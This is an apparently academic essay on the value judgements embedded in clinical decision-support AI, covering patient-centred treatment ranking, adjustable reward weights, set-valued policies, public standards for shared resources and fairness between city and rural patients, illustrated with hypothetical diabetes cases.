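McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, argues that systems with a fixed ranking of outcomes threaten shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient choose a treatment together. Her example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how well they extended life, although some terminally ill patients prefer comfort to more chemotherapy. She also worries that doctors and patients will think the computer has found the right answer and overlook the value judgement behind it.

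McDougall argues that patients' own values should shape the ranking of treatments from the start. Patients could still turn down the top-ranked treatment, but she thinks they would then only be reacting to a ranking built on someone else's values. She wants *value-flexible* systems, which rank treatments by each patient's goals. She worries even more about systems that recommend only one treatment instead of a ranked list, as most policies in clinical reinforcement learning do.

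Suppose patient 4 drives a van for a living and could lose his job after a severe hypoglycemic episode, so he considers one as bad as a 3-point rise in HbA1c. A program trained on an average value of 1 point would recommend intensive treatment, and he might never learn that the recommendation depended on that average.

Diagnostic software raises the same problem. A program that reads mammograms can estimate the probability of cancer, but someone has to choose the probability at which to call a woman back for more tests. If she considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary recall, she should return when the probability is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If she considers it four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. At a probability of 15%, she should return under the first view but not the second, so a built-in threshold overrides some women's values.

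The software could show the probability and leave the threshold to the woman and her doctor, or it could ask about her values and adjust its recommendation. Some people have no settled view, so the developer still needs a defensible default. Reinforcement learning makes both options harder because the weights affect every step of training. If patient 4 sees his risk of an episode under the recommended policy, he still doesn't know what a program trained with his own weights would have recommended.

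Di Nucci replies in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* that systems like Watson only give advice, and that the clinician and patient still make the decision. Doctors have always given advice that could sway patients, so the problem isn't new. He also thinks that machine learning could take individual values into account better than overworked cancer doctors.

The distinction between advice and decisions helps less in intensive care, where many patients can't take part in the decision. Even in a clinic, patients can't easily correct advice if they don't know which values went into it.

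Di Nucci worries that including patients' values might make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. But a reward that combines HbA1c and hypoglycaemia already contains a value judgement, whether or not it came from a patient. Developers can reduce the opacity by showing each treatment's predicted results next to the recommendation, so that a doctor can see how much the recommendation depends on the reward's weights.

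In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, Debrabander and Mertes (2021) propose a way to test part of this dispute. Researchers who study patient decision aids measure *value congruence*, how well the treatment people choose matches what they say matters to them. A trial could record how patients weigh HbA1c against hypoglycaemia before they see any recommendation, then compare how often their treatment fits those answers with and without the program. If it fit 75% of the time without the program and 60% with it, that would support McDougall's concern.

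### Adjustable weights and sets of treatments

A program with adjustable weights lets its users change the balance between outcomes without retraining it. Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, compared three such programs with three conventional ones on intensive-care records. The user of an adjustable program gives survival and a short stay weights that add up to 1, such as 0.7 and 0.3. The researchers concluded that the best adjustable program was more flexible than the conventional ones.

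The evidence for this is weak, because the study's two off-policy evaluation methods produced conflicting results. With all the weight on survival, one method scored the best adjustable program at 0.91 and a conventional program at 0.66, while the other scored them at 0.53 and 0.57. The confidence interval for the 0.91 was 0.62 wide. Bansal and Sharma also report only one combined score at each setting, so readers can't see whether survival improved as its weight increased.

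Patients would struggle to choose between values of 0.7 and 0.6 in a reward function. They could more easily say how many extra days in hospital they would accept for a one-percentage-point higher chance of survival.

A program can instead recommend several treatments and leave the final choice to clinicians or patients. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, developed a method that finds treatments with nearly the same total reward. The person choosing can then consider information that the reward leaves out, such as side effects.

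In *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026) build the set from statistical uncertainty. One of their methods estimates a range for each treatment's effect and keeps every treatment whose upper limit is at least as high as the highest lower limit among all the treatments. The table applies the method to three hypothetical diabetes drugs.

| Drug | Estimated fall in HbA1c | Range | Result |
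|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.5 | Keep: it has the highest lower limit |
| B | 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.3 | Keep: 1.3 is above 0.9 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | Drop: 0.8 is below 0.9 |

If the ranges are reliable at the 95% level, the set will contain a best treatment at least 95% of the time. But the benefit to patients depends on which treatment clinicians pick from it. The average fall would be 1.1 points if they picked A or B at random, and 1.05 if they followed past practice and chose B three times as often as A. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues report both kinds of estimate in most of their experiments, since nobody knows in advance how clinicians will choose.

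They suggest that clinicians can choose from the set based on cost, side effects and patients' preferences. This only partly answers McDougall, because the program still uses a fixed outcome to decide which treatments a patient gets to consider. Drug C might never cause hypoglycaemia, which could make it the best choice for patient 4, but the program wouldn't show it to him.

More data would leave him with even less choice. With sixteen times as many patients, the ranges would be about a quarter as wide. Drug B's upper limit would fall to 1.08 and drug A's lower limit would rise to 1.13, so only drug A would remain. The method offers a choice when researchers are unsure which drug lowers HbA1c most, but patients may disagree about which drug is best even when the drugs' effects are certain. The schizophrenia study that worked out the best drug for every weighting avoids this problem, because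 its method would keep drug C if any weighting favoured it.

### Common standards for shared resources

An individual's values can't settle how to divide something that several patients need. Zhao points out that giving one person an appointment, a monitor or an outreach call can delay care for someone else. A policy's value then has to account for waiting times and who benefits.

Suppose intensive diabetes treatment needs weekly calls from a nurse, and the clinic has time to call only one patient. Leaving hypoglycaemia aside, patient 4 would gain 1.2 points from the calls and patient 3 would gain 0.8. If each patient sets their own weights and patient 3 says that HbA1c matters twice as much to him, his gain counts as 1.6 and he gets the calls. Every patient would then have a reason to exaggerate how much HbA1c matters to them, and a common weight removes that incentive.

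A public body has a better claim to set that weight than a software developer. It is responsible for the budget, it can consult the people affected, and courts or elected politicians can hold it to account. Common definitions also let people compare organisations. CMS argues that publishing risk-adjusted outcomes will help people choose good ones, which wouldn't work if each defined success differently.

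But public payers also have an interest in saving money, and they make mistakes, as Medicare did with its four-hour antibiotic rule. They can divide a shared budget without deciding how much patient 4 should mind hypoglycaemia. A sensible division of responsibility would let public bodies define outcomes, set safety limits and decide trade-offs between patients, while patients decide trade-offs within their own care. The boundary is blurred, because a severe episode may also require an ambulance that another patient needs.

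On this division, individual clinicians shouldn't set the adjustable weights in Bansal and Sharma's study. The researchers include length of stay because long stays use up hospital resources, and they want clinicians at the bedside to balance this against survival. Two patients with the same illness could then get different treatment because one doctor worried more about hospital resources. The hospital or health system should set that weight openly and apply it to all patients.

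Public bodies and patient groups usually state their goals in words, which someone has to turn into numbers. Zhao notes that language models can help, but wants developers to be able to trace every term in the reward to the statement behind it. Otherwise, a fluent translation could hide a disagreement. For example, "Avoid dangerous lows without neglecting long-term control" fits a c of 1 as well as a c of 3.

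Testing the finished system can show which values its recommendations reflect in practice. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a proposal to test systems on short cases that depend on value judgements and to publish the results as a label. The label might show that a system's recommendations match what most insurers would choose but not what most patients would. A diabetes program could be tested on patient 4, with and without the driving job. If the recommendation stayed the same, buyers would know that the program does not account for what an episode would mean for him.

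### Fairness between groups

Weights also divide benefits and harms between groups of patients, even when the reward function doesn't include group membership. Suppose patients 1 and 2 live in a city, and patients 3 and 4 live in a rural area with few clinics.

| | City patients | Rural patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average HbA1c at start | 7.9% | 9.7% |
| Average fall, policy G | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Average fall, policy I | 0.3 | 1.9 |
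| Average at end, policy G | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Average at end, policy I | 7.6% | 7.8% |
| Meet the ACCESS target, policy G | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Meet the ACCESS target, policy I | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Zhao says that equal treatment, equal opportunity, equal benefit and equal health can each require a different policy, and that no single measure of fairness is enough to choose among them. In this example, policy I is fairer if the goal is equal health, because it leaves the groups 0.2 points apart instead of 1.4. Policy G is fairer if the goal is equal benefit, because under it the groups' average falls differ by 0.4 points instead of 1.6.

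Developers could give rural patients more weight, but they have to apply it to harms as well as benefits. Suppose a hypoglycaemic episode counts for 2 points and happens to a rural patient. With equal weights, policy G scores 2.8 and policy I scores 2.4. If each point of HbA1c counts 1.5 times as much for rural patients, policy I leads by 4.3 to 3.7. If the episode also counts 1.5 times as much, policy G leads again, by 3.7 to 3.3. Weighting only the benefits would therefore favour the policy that exposes rural patients to more hypoglycaemia.

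Equal weights aren't neutral either. If the reward subtracts the cost of each action and rural patients cost more to reach, the program will contact them less often. The cost-based algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied similarly disadvantaged Black patients.

Reporting results for each group helps, but estimates for small groups are imprecise. Zhao warns that equal but noisy results aren't evidence that a policy works equally well for everyone. An unfair weight can also distort the data that developers later use to check it. If a program contacts rural patients less, they may improve less, and the next version may learn that contacting them isn't worthwhile.
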